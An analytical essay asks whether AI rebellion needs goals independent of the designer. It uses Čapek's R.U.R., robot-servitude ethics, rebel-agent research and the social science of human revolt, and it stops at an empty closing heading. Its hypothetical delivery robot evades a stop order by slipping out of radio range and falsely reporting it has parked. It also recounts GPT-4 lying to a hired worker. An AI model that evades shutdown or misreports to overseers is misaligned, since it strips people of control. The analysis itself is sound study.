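# Whether AI rebellion requires frustrated prior goals, as human revolt against coercion does

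## The argument that a designed mind has nothing to revolt over

An AI rebellion is a scenario in which artificial agents built to work for people turn against human control. The idea took its lasting form in 1920, when the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote a play about a revolt of manufactured workers and introduced the word "robot". Philosophers and computer scientists have since asked whether such a revolt makes sense. People who rebel against a master have wishes that the master overrides, whereas a machine wants, if it wants anything, what its makers designed it to want. On one view, the machine therefore has no reason to rebel.

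The English version of Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) is set in an island factory that supplies artificial workers to every country. The engineer who designed the robots left out whatever does not help a worker to work. The managers assure a visitor, Helena Glory, that the robots have "no will of their own", and a robot typist calmly says she would let the staff cut her to pieces. Now and then a robot throws down what it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp, blame it on a fault in the mechanism and send the robot to the stamping mill. Helena wonders whether it is a sort of revolt.

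Ten years later a robot called Radius smashes the statues in Helena's house and announces that he wants no master and would like to be master over people. By then a robot organisation has ordered the killing of all mankind. With the factory under siege, the physiologist Dr Gall confesses that he secretly changed the robots' character, chiefly their "irritability", and Helena admits that he did it because she wanted it. According to the synopsis printed with the play, Gall altered only a few hundred robots, enough to supply ringleaders. The millions of others presumably kept following orders, which now came from other robots.

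The plot is not evidence about real machines, and Čapek told critics that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", according to the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. But the plot did set a pattern. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in the 2012 book chapter *Designing People to Serve*, finds the same tension in almost all robot fiction. People would like intelligent servants but suspect that having them would be slavery, and their guilt often turns into a fear that the miserable servants will rise up violently and win. If Petersen is right about the psychology, the fear depends on the servants being miserable. Servants who enjoyed the work would not have that motive to revolt.

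### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent revolts against a controller only if the controller frustrates one of the agent's goals.
2. The frustrated goal must be one that the controller did not supply.
3. A designed agent has only the goals that its makers gave it.
4. The makers of a designed agent, or people acting for them, are also its controllers.
5. So a designed agent has nothing to revolt over.

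To frustrate a goal here means to block it. A locked door frustrates a cleaning robot's goal of reaching the next room whether or not the robot feels anything about it. A given goal is one that an agent has because its designer, trainer or user put it there. A grievance is more than frustration because it is a complaint that someone has wrongly blocked one's goals. The argument does not mention grievance, though much of the drama in *R.U.R.* depends on it.

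The conclusion follows if the four premises hold. The first two generalise from human cases in which the enslaved or conquered wanted something before the master arrived, and the master stood in the way. Theories of human revolt complicate this picture considerably. The third sounds like little more than a description of what designing a mind would involve. Readers are likely to overlook the fourth, which does not hold in Čapek's plot. Domin, the factory's general manager, knew nothing of Gall's alterations, and the governments that bought the robots as soldiers had no part in designing them. Whatever Radius wanted, the people whose orders he refused had not given him that desire, so his revolt is compatible with premises 1 and 2.

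It also casts some doubt on premise 3. Gall made the robots more irritable and more human, and he admits he had to reckon with the consequences, but nothing suggests that he intended to make them want to rule people. It is unclear from the premise whether a goal that arises as a side effect of the design counts as "given" by the maker.

### Petersen's willing servants

Petersen (2007) supplies much of the philosophical material that a defender of the argument needs, although he was addressing a different question. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, he asks whether it would be permissible to build robots with minds comparable to ours that are designed to want to do work people find unpleasant. He grants that such robots would be persons with full moral standing, and that enslaving a person is wrong whatever the person is made of. But he argues that they would not be slaves, because a slave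 has to work against his or her will, and a robot that wants to do the laundry is not working against its will.

Petersen's argument depends heavily on the servant being designed "from scratch". He considers it uncontroversially wrong to rewrite an existing person's desires so that he likes serving, because that person would have objected before the change. A servant designed from scratch to be willing has no earlier self who would have objected.

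This argument relies on a view of intelligence as adaptability in pursuit of goals, which leaves open what the goals are. Petersen asks the reader to imagine a retriever, a dog bred to enjoy fetching, becoming far cleverer while enjoying fetching as much as before. It would be very resourceful about fetching. Anyone who supposes that it must eventually find fetching beneath it is crediting it with human tastes. A well-designed laundry robot would likewise want to do laundry.

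The later chapter makes the case by small steps. Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that builds a person to order, in flesh or metal, with any set of inborn appetites. One button produces an ordinary child. Others produce a child with no taste for tobacco, or one with a great love of mathematics. Later buttons produce a person who most enjoys making other people happy, and the last produce people who delight in folded laundry or a well-run sewage works. At each button he asks what has changed to make pressing it wrong, and he has trouble finding an answer. If evolution, over hundreds of millions of years, produced humans with an inborn passion for art, nobody would call them unfree. The machine could make an exact molecular copy of one of them, and it would be strange if the copy were less free than the original because of how it came to exist.

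The objection most relevant to rebellion is that a purpose someone else designed into a creature is never really the creature's own. Petersen finds this objection in the work of the philosopher Steve Torrance and thinks it rules out too much, since it implies that humans would not be people if God had designed them. He also argues that a retriever's desire to fetch is plainly its own, even though breeders put it there. He suspects that critics are unknowingly thinking of a different case, brainwashing someone who already has contrary desires.

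He is not fully comfortable with his conclusion. He ends the chapter by admitting that he sometimes cannot shake the feeling that "there is something ethically fishy here", and in the earlier paper he warns that people who sell willing robots will have every incentive to find the arrangement acceptable.

All of this concerns whether making such servants would wrong them. Petersen does not make the further claim that they would not revolt. Whether someone is wronged does not settle whether they revolt, since people put up with terrible wrongs without rising, and an agent might resist somebody who has done it no wrong. Getting from "not a slave" to "will not rebel" requires assuming that the makers install the desire they intended, that the desire lasts, and that the controllers keep letting the servant act on it.

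Petersen himself describes how the last two could fail. He thinks a person can reflect on a desire and reject it, as Gandhi did with the desire to eat, and that a laundry robot might do the same with its desire to do laundry. The robot would find this about as hard as humans find giving up food or sex. If it succeeded, forcing it back to work would be slavery. He also imagines the demand for laundry vanishing, because of disposable clothes in one paper and a fashion for nudity in the other. The owners would then owe the robot something, and he suggests they keep it supplied with unnecessarily dirty clothes. He compares switching the robot off to euthanasia, since robots are "likely to have self-preservation as a rational desire".

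The vanished laundry is awkward for the five-step argument. The robot's only relevant desire came from its makers, and they or their customers are now blocking it. Petersen's defence of willing servitude needs the desire to be the robot's own, even though someone else gave it that desire. Otherwise the robot is merely a tool for other people's purposes, which he denies. But if the desire is the robot's own, blocking it frustrates the robot as truly as captivity frustrates a captive. A defender of the argument can hardly treat the desire as the robot's own to deny that it is a slave, then treat it as the master's to deny that the robot has anything to lose.

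### Two senses of "prior goal"

People who find the argument persuasive often say that humans have "prior" desires, which exist before coercion begins, and that machines do not. "Prior" can mean either earlier or independent. An earlier goal is one the agent already had when the order or change arrived, regardless of who gave it that goal. An independent goal is one that does not come from the party now controlling the agent.

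When slavers capture someone, that person's wish to go home is earlier than the capture and independent of the captors. The laundry robot wanted to wash before it was told there would be no more washing, but if the people who told it this also installed the wish, the wish is not independent of them. A goal can also be independent without being earlier. If a stranger hacks into the robot an hour after its owner has told it to stay indoors, and the stranger gives it an errand in town, the errand is independent of the owner but later than the owner's order.

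The thesis that rebellion requires a frustrated prior goal is close to trivial if "prior" means earlier. An agent that resists on purpose does so for the sake of some goal, and it would have no reason to resist if obeying served that goal just as well. There are a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that acquires a taste for defiance at the moment it hears an order. Read this way, the thesis is not reassuring, because any agent with goals meets the condition as soon as someone obstructs one of them.

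If "prior" means independent, the thesis is that an agent whose every goal came from its controller will never purposefully resist that controller. This is a substantive claim, because a single clear case of such resistance would disprove it. Only this reading supports the conclusion in step 5.

The argument uses "prior" in two senses. "Revolt needs a prior goal" sounds undeniable when "prior" means "earlier", and "A designed agent has no prior goals" sounds right when it means "independent". Because the word changes meaning between the two premises, they don't show that a designed agent has nothing to revolt over.

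### A delivery robot that does not stop

This leaves the question of what rebellion could be for an agent whose motives all came from its makers. Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel across town when the dispatcher, who has the authority to halt it, orders it to stop, but the robot keeps driving. Whether this counts as rebellion depends on the robot's reason for continuing.

If the robot keeps moving because its brake is worn, it has malfunctioned, and its goals don't explain the failure. If its software interprets "stop" as "stop at the next address", the robot has misunderstood. It is carrying out the order as it interprets it, and a clearer message will fix the problem.

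Suppose instead that the dispatcher's order to halt arrives while the robot is on a railway crossing, and that the company has built in a rule against halting on the rails. The robot clears the track, halts, and reports why. This is authorised refusal, because people with authority over the dispatcher permitted the robot to act against the order.

Now take away the crossing. The developers trained the robot to deliver as many parcels on time as it can, and a halt would make this one late. Its planning software has found that robots which pass through a certain underpass lose the radio signal and finish their rounds, so it goes through the underpass, treating the stop order much as it treats a puddle. That is resistance, a broad term for action that works against an order, a shutdown or a modification, whatever the motive. (The refusal on the crossing falls under it too.)

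Rebellion is narrower than resistance in general because it is purposeful resistance to a controller's authority. To rebel, the robot would have to represent the dispatcher as someone entitled to halt it and act to thwart that authority, perhaps by disabling its receiver and falsely reporting that it has parked. From the pavement, this could look exactly like the trip through the underpass or a broken radio. The managers and Helena had the same difficulty with Robot's Cramp. It is hard to establish how far a given machine represents anything as an authority, so the border between resistance and rebellion is the least sharp of those drawn here.

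Even in the rebellious version, the robot's motive is to deliver parcels, and the company supplied that motive. Such an agent cannot reject all of its controllers' purposes, since it has no others, but it can reject their authority over how, when and whether to pursue them. It then acts on the goals it was trained to have and disobeys a newer order that conflicts with them. It might even disobey out of a wish to serve.

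One could object that the robot is not really rebelling, because a real rebel acts in his own name. Defining rebellion that way would make the thesis about independent goals true by definition, but it would not help the dispatcher predict whether the robot will stop. The robot may also fit that definition. If a desire that breeders put into a dog is still the dog's own, as in Petersen's retriever example, then the robot that insists on delivering is also acting in its own name.

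### Rebel agents in computer science

One strand of AI research uses the language of revolt for much milder behavior. In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) define a rebel agent as one that can resist the goals or plans others give it, or object more broadly to how other agents think and behave. In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) concede that the word might seem too strong and explain that they use it as an umbrella term for reluctance, protest and refusal.

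Aha and Coman take their examples from the life of someone called Cara. As a small child, she says no to her parents. As an engineer, she refuses to continue with a project unless her supervisor delays the release so the team can fix a flaw that might endanger users. Aha and Coman suggest that her name could stand for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent", and ask why the same behaviour should seem sinister in a machine. They classify rebellion by whether it is open or implicit, whether it concerns the agent's own behaviour or someone else's, and whether the agent is responding to a request or raising the matter itself. They call refusing a request to change one's own behaviour "non-compliance". They also divide an episode of rebellion into stages, from the build-up to the aftermath, and ask whether a program might rebel once a variable for discontent passes a threshold.

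They argue that rebellion usually starts with a discrepancy between the agent's motivation and the task it has received, and that this discrepancy usually arises because the two parties know different things. In the terms above, the trigger is a frustrated earlier goal. It does not require independence from the designer, because in this research programme the designer decides what the agent's motivation is. The agent is generally not an adversary of the person it refuses, and the two may share goals. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, recommend building such agents for much the same reason: an order may turn out to cause harm that nobody could foresee when giving it, and the machine should then decline and explain why.

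Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, show how refusal can work in software. They trace the term "rebel agents" to a 2014 paper on computer-game characters, which might refuse a player's command to steal because the game defines them as lawful and good. Their program is a standard type of planner, a hierarchical task network, which breaks a task such as "reach the green square" into simpler tasks until only single actions remain. They add built-in directives, each a function δ that takes a state of the world *s* and returns "true" if something is wrong, such as the agent being inside a forbidden zone. Before carrying out an action *a*, the planner evaluates δ(*s*) for the present state and δ(*a*(*s*)) for the state the action would produce. If either is true, it changes the plan.

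The change takes one of two forms. A "nonadaptive" agent stops and waits for a new command. An "adaptive" agent lists the actions that violate no directive, picks the one that brings it closest to its assigned destination, and makes a new plan from there. For comparison, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran a "compliant" agent that ignores the directives and does the task.

In the main test, five simulated drones cross a 20-by-20 grid with ten hazard zones, which in most runs vanish and reappear elsewhere. A simulated user assigns each drone a destination. Over 100 runs at each setting, the adaptive drones reached between 4 and 4.5 of their five destinations on average, the compliant ones 2 to 3, and the nonadaptive ones 2 to 2.5. The adaptive and nonadaptive drones, which are both rebellious types, never entered a hazard zone, while the compliant drones entered one about four to six times per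 run. In a second test, a game character collects gold on a map full of monsters. A "coward" directive makes it walk around monsters and give up on gold it was told to fetch if a monster is sitting on it. The coward never died, while a compliant version of the character died in more than half its games.

The perfect safety record is weak evidence because a violation could hardly occur. The planner checks every next step, and the simulation never drops a hazard on top of an agent or traps it. The authors also note that a rule like "avoid red zones" can work as an ordinary safety constraint, with no special deliberation about whether to disobey. Like the delivery robot on the railway crossing, the simulation gives no evidence about machines that resist when nobody planned for it.

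The drone example does show how commonly premise 4 fails. The designer wrote the directive, but the user gives the orders. To the designer, the drone's aversion to red zones is a given goal like any other. To the user it is an independent goal, since the user did not supply it and may not want it. Most software that people use was written by someone else, so a machine can be wholly designed and still have goals that its user never gave it.

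### How goals get into a machine

Premise 3 also needs a closer look, because makers do not write down every goal their machine will have. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Clean laundry is a final goal for Petersen's robot, which pursues it "as an end in itself". The delivery robot's goal of keeping its battery charged is instrumental. Its makers do not have to install this goal if the robot can work out that it needs a charged battery to deliver parcels. It is fair to call such a goal given, since it derives from one the makers supplied, but they may never have thought of it.

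Even the final goals of large language models, the programs behind current chatbots and many AI agents, are hard to identify. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing, most of it by people with no connection to the company. Nobody specifies any aim beyond prediction, but a model that can continue the speech of a character who wants something has learned how that want affects what the character says and does. In later training, developers show the model good answers or reward some outputs over others, which can leave it with tendencies that persist across tasks. The developers produce these tendencies but may not have intended them. A prompt, the text a model receives in use, includes standing instructions from the business that deploys it as well as the user's request, and can give the model a task for a session without changing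 the model itself.

Premise 3 fits the prompt best, since a controller states a goal there explicitly. It fits pretraining worst, because although the developers chose the text and ran the training, and so in one sense put there whatever the model learned, the text expresses the wants of millions of writers and their characters, many of whom disliked taking orders.

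## What frustration does in human revolt

The first two premises of the argument for docile machines are that agents revolt only when a goal is blocked, and that this goal must come from somewhere other than the controller. Both are generalisations from human behaviour. Social scientists have tested the first for half a century, with mixed results. The second is much harder to test, because servants nearly always have goals of their own before a master acquires them. A few rulers took young boys and raised them to be loyal, but some of those boys later overthrew a sultan.

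### From a gap to a revolt

*Why Men Rebel* (1970), by the American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, contains the best-known theory of revolt as a response to frustration. *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011) restated and revised the argument forty years later. The theory starts from relative deprivation, a gap that people perceive between what they feel entitled to have in life (their "value expectations") and what they think they can get and keep (their "value capabilities").

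Both halves of the gap are beliefs, so poverty alone doesn't produce it. A family with very little may not feel deprived if it expects no more, while a comfortable family may feel very deprived. Gurr mentions protesters against globalisation, who are mainly young people in rich countries that benefit from it.

The gap can open in several ways. Capabilities can fall while expectations stay the same, as when a war ruins farmers who had been getting by. Expectations can rise while capabilities don't, as when people who have never had a vote come to think they are owed one. Or both can rise for years until capabilities fall and expectations keep rising, a pattern the sociologist James Davies had already used in 1962 to explain revolutions.

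People become frustrated, and then angry, when they perceive a gap between what they feel entitled to and what they think they can get. How dangerous the anger is depends on how intensely and how widely people feel the gap, and on whether they believe political action is justified and likely to work. It also depends on how well they are organised compared with the government's capacity to repress them or channel their anger elsewhere. Most deprivation therefore never leads to revolt.

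Relative deprivation is narrower than frustration because it requires people to feel "entitled" to what they lack. The cleaning robot behind its locked door isn't experiencing relative deprivation unless it thinks it ought to be in the next room. Relative deprivation is close to grievance, and Gurr says that in his later work he used "grievances" and "sense of injustice" for the same state of mind.

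He also withdrew part of the theory. The 1970 version treated political violence as a non-rational reaction to frustration, with calculation added later, mostly by leaders. He now thinks he was wrong to suggest that people who react violently to injustice are non-rational, and he credits the political scientist Mark Lichbach with showing that the sequence from anger to rebellion fits a rational-choice account. If that is right, people whose goals are blocked can also revolt because they calculate that they would gain from it.

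By the 1980s relative deprivation theory had fallen out of favour. Walker and Smith, in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, partly blame two devastating reviews. They write that the theory was seductive as an explanation after the event but did less well in many direct tests. David Snyder and Charles Tilly had raised a more basic difficulty in 1972, which is that every society contains aggrieved and frustrated people, and most of the time they aren't rebelling.

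### Motive and opportunity

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, make much the same objection with more data. They compare explaining a rebellion to solving a murder, since both require finding a motive and an opportunity, and they suspect opportunity is scarcer. Many people have reasons to fight their government, but few can pay, arm and hide an army.

Their data cover 161 countries from 1960 to 1999. They count an internal conflict as a civil war if it causes at least 1,000 combat-related deaths a year and each side suffers at least 5 per cent of them, a condition that excludes massacres. This gives 79 wars. They divide the period into five-year episodes and check whether a war broke out in each.

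The method is logistic regression. Each country in each episode gets a score *W*, a weighted sum of its characteristics, and its estimated risk of war is *p* = e^*W* / (1 + e^*W*). For a country that is average on every characteristic, *W* is −2.043 and the risk is 11.5 per cent over five years.

Some of the characteristics stand for opportunity. Rebels can seize or tax exports of raw materials. Schooling and economic growth raise the earnings a young man gives up by enlisting. A recent war leaves behind weapons and people who know how to use them. Collier and Hoeffler expected non-economists to find the point about lost earnings fanciful, so they cite the Russian civil war, in which peasant soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer, when they had a harvest to bring in, as in winter. Other characteristics stand for grievance, chiefly inequality, lack of political rights, and ethnic or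 religious division.

Measures of opportunity predicted civil war much better than measures of grievance. A country whose raw-material exports equal a third of its national income has an estimated risk of about 22 per cent, against about 1 per cent for a country with no such exports. If male enrolment in secondary school is ten percentage points higher, the average country's risk falls from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent. Straight after a war, the risk of another is about 32 per cent, and it falls by roughly one percentage point a year. Inequality of income or land made no detectable difference. Political repression predicted war when the model included only grievance measures, but not once opportunity measures were added. Only one grievance measure still predicted war. The risk nearly doubles under "ethnic dominance", meaning that the largest ethnic group makes up between 45 and 90 per cent of the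 population.

Several of these measures fit both explanations. Young men without schooling or prospects are cheap to recruit, but they may also be angry about lacking them. Collier and Hoeffler reply that if poverty led to revolt by making people angry, inequality should matter too. They admit that they cannot observe motives, and that their evidence fits rebels fighting over widespread or exaggerated grievances as well as it fits rebels fighting for loot.

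A condition can be necessary for revolt and still be too common to predict where revolts happen, so this result weakens the first premise less than it seems to. If everybody in town hated a murdered man, hatred wouldn't help a detective identify the killer, but it could still have been the killer's motive.

Rebels who fight for loot fit the first premise less easily. Some economists model insurgents as bandits who have no complaint against the government and just want the diamonds it guards. Their goal is blocked only in the sense that soldiers stand between them and the mine, but that is enough to satisfy the premise as worded. A premise that required a grievance would exclude them.

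### Inequality between groups

Collier and Hoeffler measured income inequality mainly with the Gini coefficient, which compares individuals or households across a country. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, argue that people usually fight as members of groups rather than as individuals, and a country's Gini can be unremarkable even when one ethnic group is far poorer than another or shut out of government. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, similarly criticize the usual index of ethnic diversity because it doesn't measure who is excluded from power.

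No worldwide survey of income by ethnic group existed, so Cederman and colleagues estimated incomes from maps. They laid the settlement areas of politically relevant ethnic groups over a grid of local economic output in 1990 and used the output inside each area to calculate the group's income per head, *g*. Their main measure of inequality, [ln(*g*/*G*)]², compares this with the country's average, *G*. It is zero for a group at the average and grows as the group's income moves further above or below it. They counted a group as entering a war when a rebel organisation fought in its name and a significant number of the group's members took part.

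Their preferred sample runs from 1991 to 2005 and leaves out groups of under half a million people, for which the map method is unreliable. It has 3,967 group-years and only 42 outbreaks of war. They estimate that a group twice or half as rich as the average has about 2.3 times the odds of entering a war in a given year as an otherwise similar group at the average. For a group three times or a third as rich, the odds are about eight times as high. Exclusion from national government roughly triples the odds on top of that.

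The theory of relative deprivation can accommodate rich groups that fight. The Slovenes were among the wealthiest groups in Yugoslavia and among the first to leave. Prosperous regions often believe that they subsidise everyone else, and people can resent losing what they think they have earned as much as never having had it.

With only 42 outbreaks, the estimates are fragile, although they held up when Cederman and colleagues removed the richest and poorest groups and subtracted oil income. The link appears in wars over territory but not in wars for control of the government, which may be because the method depends on geography. The method also can't analyze groups who live intermingled, such as the Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. Cederman and colleagues didn't measure resentment. They infer it from the inequality, with support from psychology and case studies, and say they have no direct evidence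 of the mechanism. They have a good case that Collier and Hoeffler dismissed grievance too early, but whether grievance caused these outbreaks remains an open question.

### Why quiet does not mean content

In data like these, a peaceful year counts as a zero, whatever people were thinking at the time. James Scott studied such a period in *Weapons of the weak*. He spent two years, from 1978 to 1980, in a rice-farming community of 70 households in Kedah, Malaysia, where farming was changing fast and nobody was in revolt. In an essay on everyday resistance, Scott argues that much of the politics of powerless people consists of acts such as foot-dragging and pretended compliance, which observers overlook because nobody declares them to be political.

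Scott's later work distinguishes the "public transcript", what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. According to *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), an essay on the social-science blog Understanding Society, Scott thinks the deference in the public transcript is superficial. Slaves who hide their anger from the master express it in their own quarters. Both sides have reasons to keep up the public performance, so an observer who sees only that performance will keep finding evidence that the ruled agree with their rulers.

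Scott argued that oppressed people stay quiet more from fear of punishment than because they believe in the order that oppresses them or think it inevitable. In a passage that the advocacy site C4SS quotes, he adds that people can hate their society without knowing of a different one. According to a reader of Understanding Society, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell objected that Scott reads too much resistance into small acts and misses how far peasants had resigned themselves to exploitation. Part of Scott's evidence also comes from novels. He shows that people who seem calm can be furious, but not that they usually are.

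Scott's peasants hide what they want, but the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster wrote about people who have stopped wanting what they can't have. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has shrunk to fit what the person can have, without the person intending or noticing the change. This differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from trying something and finding that one doesn't care for it. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it tends to reverse when the options change, as the fox's would if he could reach the grapes.

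In terms of relative deprivation, the fox has closed the gap between what he expects and what he can get by lowering his expectations. His contentment is genuine, so he has no hidden transcript. But it depends on the grapes staying out of reach, so a ruler who gives people more options may revive wants they had given up. Elster doubted that rulers can produce this kind of resignation at will. Rulers benefit from it, but people mostly produce it in themselves. Petersen's willing servants differ from the fox because they never gave up an earlier want.

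### Soldiers raised for loyalty

Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt in the 1240s, wanted soldiers loyal only to him, so he bought large numbers of Turkic boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Such slave soldiers, or mamluks, arrived with no family or allies in the country. Instructors converted them to Islam and trained them for years, then the master freed them and gave them a place in his army. The historian David Ayalon held that the system rested on each man's loyalty to the master who had bought and freed him and to his comrades from the same household. Later historians think these bonds were looser.

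Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was in the Nile delta. His mamluks helped defeat it. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, promoted his own followers over his father's men and, according to the chroniclers, threatened them while drunk. The mamluks killed him in May 1250. They enthroned al-Salih's widow, then one of his mamluk officers, and mamluks or their descendants ruled Egypt until 1517.

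The killers showed little sign of acting on wishes from before their capture. They didn't go home or free other boys from the trade, and Mamluk rulers went on buying boys from abroad for two and a half centuries. Early attachments could survive the training, since Barquq, a Circassian mamluk who became sultan in 1382, brought his father to Egypt. But the men of 1250 stood to lose their posts and probably their lives, and they had gained those posts through service. They also had an extraordinary opportunity, because they were an armed regiment fresh from a victory and the heir had barely arrived.

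The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's infantry, are a less clear case. For generations, Ottoman officials had taken boys from Christian villages, mostly in the Balkans, converted them and trained them for the corps. By 1622 many Janissaries had joined by other routes, often as the sons of Janissaries, and many had wives and trades in Istanbul, so childhood training doesn't account for all of them. Osman II, who was seventeen, blamed the corps for a disappointing campaign against Poland. When he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, the soldiers suspected that he really planned to raise a new army to replace them. They rose in May and restored his uncle Mustafa to the throne, and Osman was dead within days.

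In *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010), the historian Baki Tezcan treats the revolt as a defence of limits on royal power. A less flattering reading is that the soldiers were protecting their pay and privileges. In either reading, they were not fighting for the villages that some of them came from, and they replaced one member of the dynasty with another.

Some men did return to the loyalties they had before their training. The Albanian nobleman Skanderbeg went to the Ottoman court as a hostage in his youth and served the sultan as a commander. In 1443 he deserted, seized the fortress of Krujë and returned to Christianity. Unlike a boy from the slave market, he had a family claim to go back to.

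Whether the revolts of 1250 and 1622 count against the second premise depends on who the controller was. If it was the individual sultan, they don't, because Turanshah had given his father's mamluks nothing and Osman hadn't created the Janissaries' privileges. If it was the dynasty, they do, because these men fought to keep a position that the dynasty had given them and then threatened.

A defender of the premise can reply that the trainers supplied only part of the motive. They gave the boys a regiment and a salary to lose, but the boys already feared death and liked rank. This reply is fair, and it applies to every human revolt, because anyone who is trained already has desires that the trainer didn't supply. Human revolts therefore can't show what an agent without any such desires would do.

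### Whose desires they are

Human desires can have outside causes, even though some people argue that this is true only of machines. Nobody chooses to feel hunger or to miss the village they grew up in. Evolution accounts for some wants, and parents and neighbours instil others, often on purpose. Suppose a mother raises her daughter to be proud, and a conqueror later humiliates the daughter. She didn't choose her pride, but it still sets her against the conqueror, because he didn't instil it and has to work against it.

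So the distinguishing feature of a coerced person is that their desires come from someone or something other than the coercer. Now suppose the mother who instilled her daughter's pride is also the one who humiliates her. The daughter may well defy her. The case isn't clean, again because the mother didn't shape everything in her daughter, but it is hard to believe that the daughter would submit if her mother had shaped a little more.

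A designed agent could resist with much less than this. It needs only a goal, an obstacle, and a way around it. It needn't be angry, if Lichbach is right that calculation can drive the sequence. Anger does make people fight even when they stand to lose more than they gain, and Cederman and colleagues cite experiments in which people accept a loss to punish others who break a norm. An agent without that disposition would presumably resist only when doing so served its goals, not for revenge. It also needn't feel entitled to anything or compare its situation with anyone else's, though both matter a great deal in human revolts.

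The findings on opportunity apply to AI with little change, because they concern what a rebel is able to do. If an agent would lose by resisting, its obedience is weak evidence of how it would act if it had little to lose by resisting. Scott's caution also applies, at least to an agent that can tell when its controllers are watching.

An agent designed from scratch would have no lost home and no abandoned wants that might return. It could still be in the position of al-Salih's mamluks if its makers gave it aims or loyalties that suited one controller and it then passed to another who wanted something else.

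## Whether the expectation of revolt projects human psychology onto machines

An agent can resist its controllers without anger or pride, but the rebellious machines of fiction usually have both. Čapek's Radius wants to be master over people. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of a crew that plans to disconnect it, then pleads for its life. Several scientists and philosophers think that serious predictions of AI revolt repeat fiction's mistake of assuming that a machine wants what people would want in its place.

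### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019) argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that people who fear enslavement by machines confuse intelligence with motivation. He agrees with Petersen that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. In his account, human brains combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, but an engineer can build the reasoning without the desire.

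The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make the same argument about survival in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Even very simple animals have an instinct to stay alive because it helped their ancestors reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry. LeCun and Zador also cite intelligent animals in which social dominance plays little part. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. In both species it is the males who fight over access to females, so LeCun and Zador suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

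Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, base this argument on the history of AI, not on an assumption that minds are harmless. They argue that people would have good reason to expect some human vices in an intelligent alien, because its species would have evolved through the same kind of competition as humans. AIs have not gone through that competition. Boudry and Friederich accept that if AIs ever copied themselves and competed in the wild, the forecast would change.

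Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (2026) that an animal wants to stay alive wherever it is and whatever it is doing, while a chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it picks good moves in the current game. The program will do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it one move before checkmate. Unplugging doesn't even frustrate it, because its goal is to choose a move in a given position and the power supply has no bearing on that choice. Boudry thinks engineers should limit the goals of more capable systems in the same way, so that a system pursues its task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. If they succeed, a shutdown will not block any goal the machine has.

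The evidence from animals supports less than this, because it concerns dominance, and an agent with no wish to rule may still resist. Boudry quotes Pinker's joke that one advanced form of intelligence did evolve without the urge to conquer, namely women. He concedes in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals in life. This concession matters more to the question of rebellion, since even an orangutan that has never tried to dominate anyone will fight a person who tries to cage it. The case for a docile machine therefore depends on the claims that it has no survival instinct and that its goals are narrow.

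### Where the fear comes from

In the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), the psychologist Iris Berent offers an explanation for why so many people expect machines to have such drives, even if they have none. People expect a ball to move only when something pushes it, and a person to go to the fridge because the person wants something. A robot vacuum cleaner fits neither expectation, since it is plainly an object but seems to act on what it knows. Berent thinks people find this hard to tolerate. Instead of accepting that silicon and plastic can process information, they credit the machine with an immaterial mind and a will of its own, and start to see a faithful servant as a rebel. She sees the same pattern in Frankenstein's creature and in the golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend.

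Berent cites extensive testing in many kinds of society as evidence that people intuitively see thought as separate from matter, but she relies mostly on old stories to connect that intuition to a fear of revolt. Some of her reassurance is also out of date, such as her example of Siri listing the nearest McDonald's when asked for restaurants other than McDonald's.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares one frightening story with the records behind it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that the language model GPT-4, unable to solve the picture puzzles websites use to keep out robots, went online and hired a human to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, researchers had told the model to hire somebody. They had also given it an account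 on the hiring site, a false name and a credit card, and they nudged it when it lost track of the task. Harari didn't mention any of this, so his listeners could easily conclude that the model came up with the scheme itself.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed for the essay, thinks fluent language encourages the illusion. People don't imagine that Sora, a program that generates videos, is plotting to avoid being shut down before it finishes a video.

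Even if these explanations are right and the fear comes entirely from projection, the fear could still be correct. Berent accepts this, and writes that her account does not prove a robot rebellion impossible. Anyone who expects a revolt only because it is easy to picture should become less confident on learning why it is easy to picture, but her account does not weaken other reasons for expecting one.

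In the full version of the GPT-4 story, for example, the model showed no ambition but deceived a person to finish a task that other people had set.

### Whether contented obedience is also a projection

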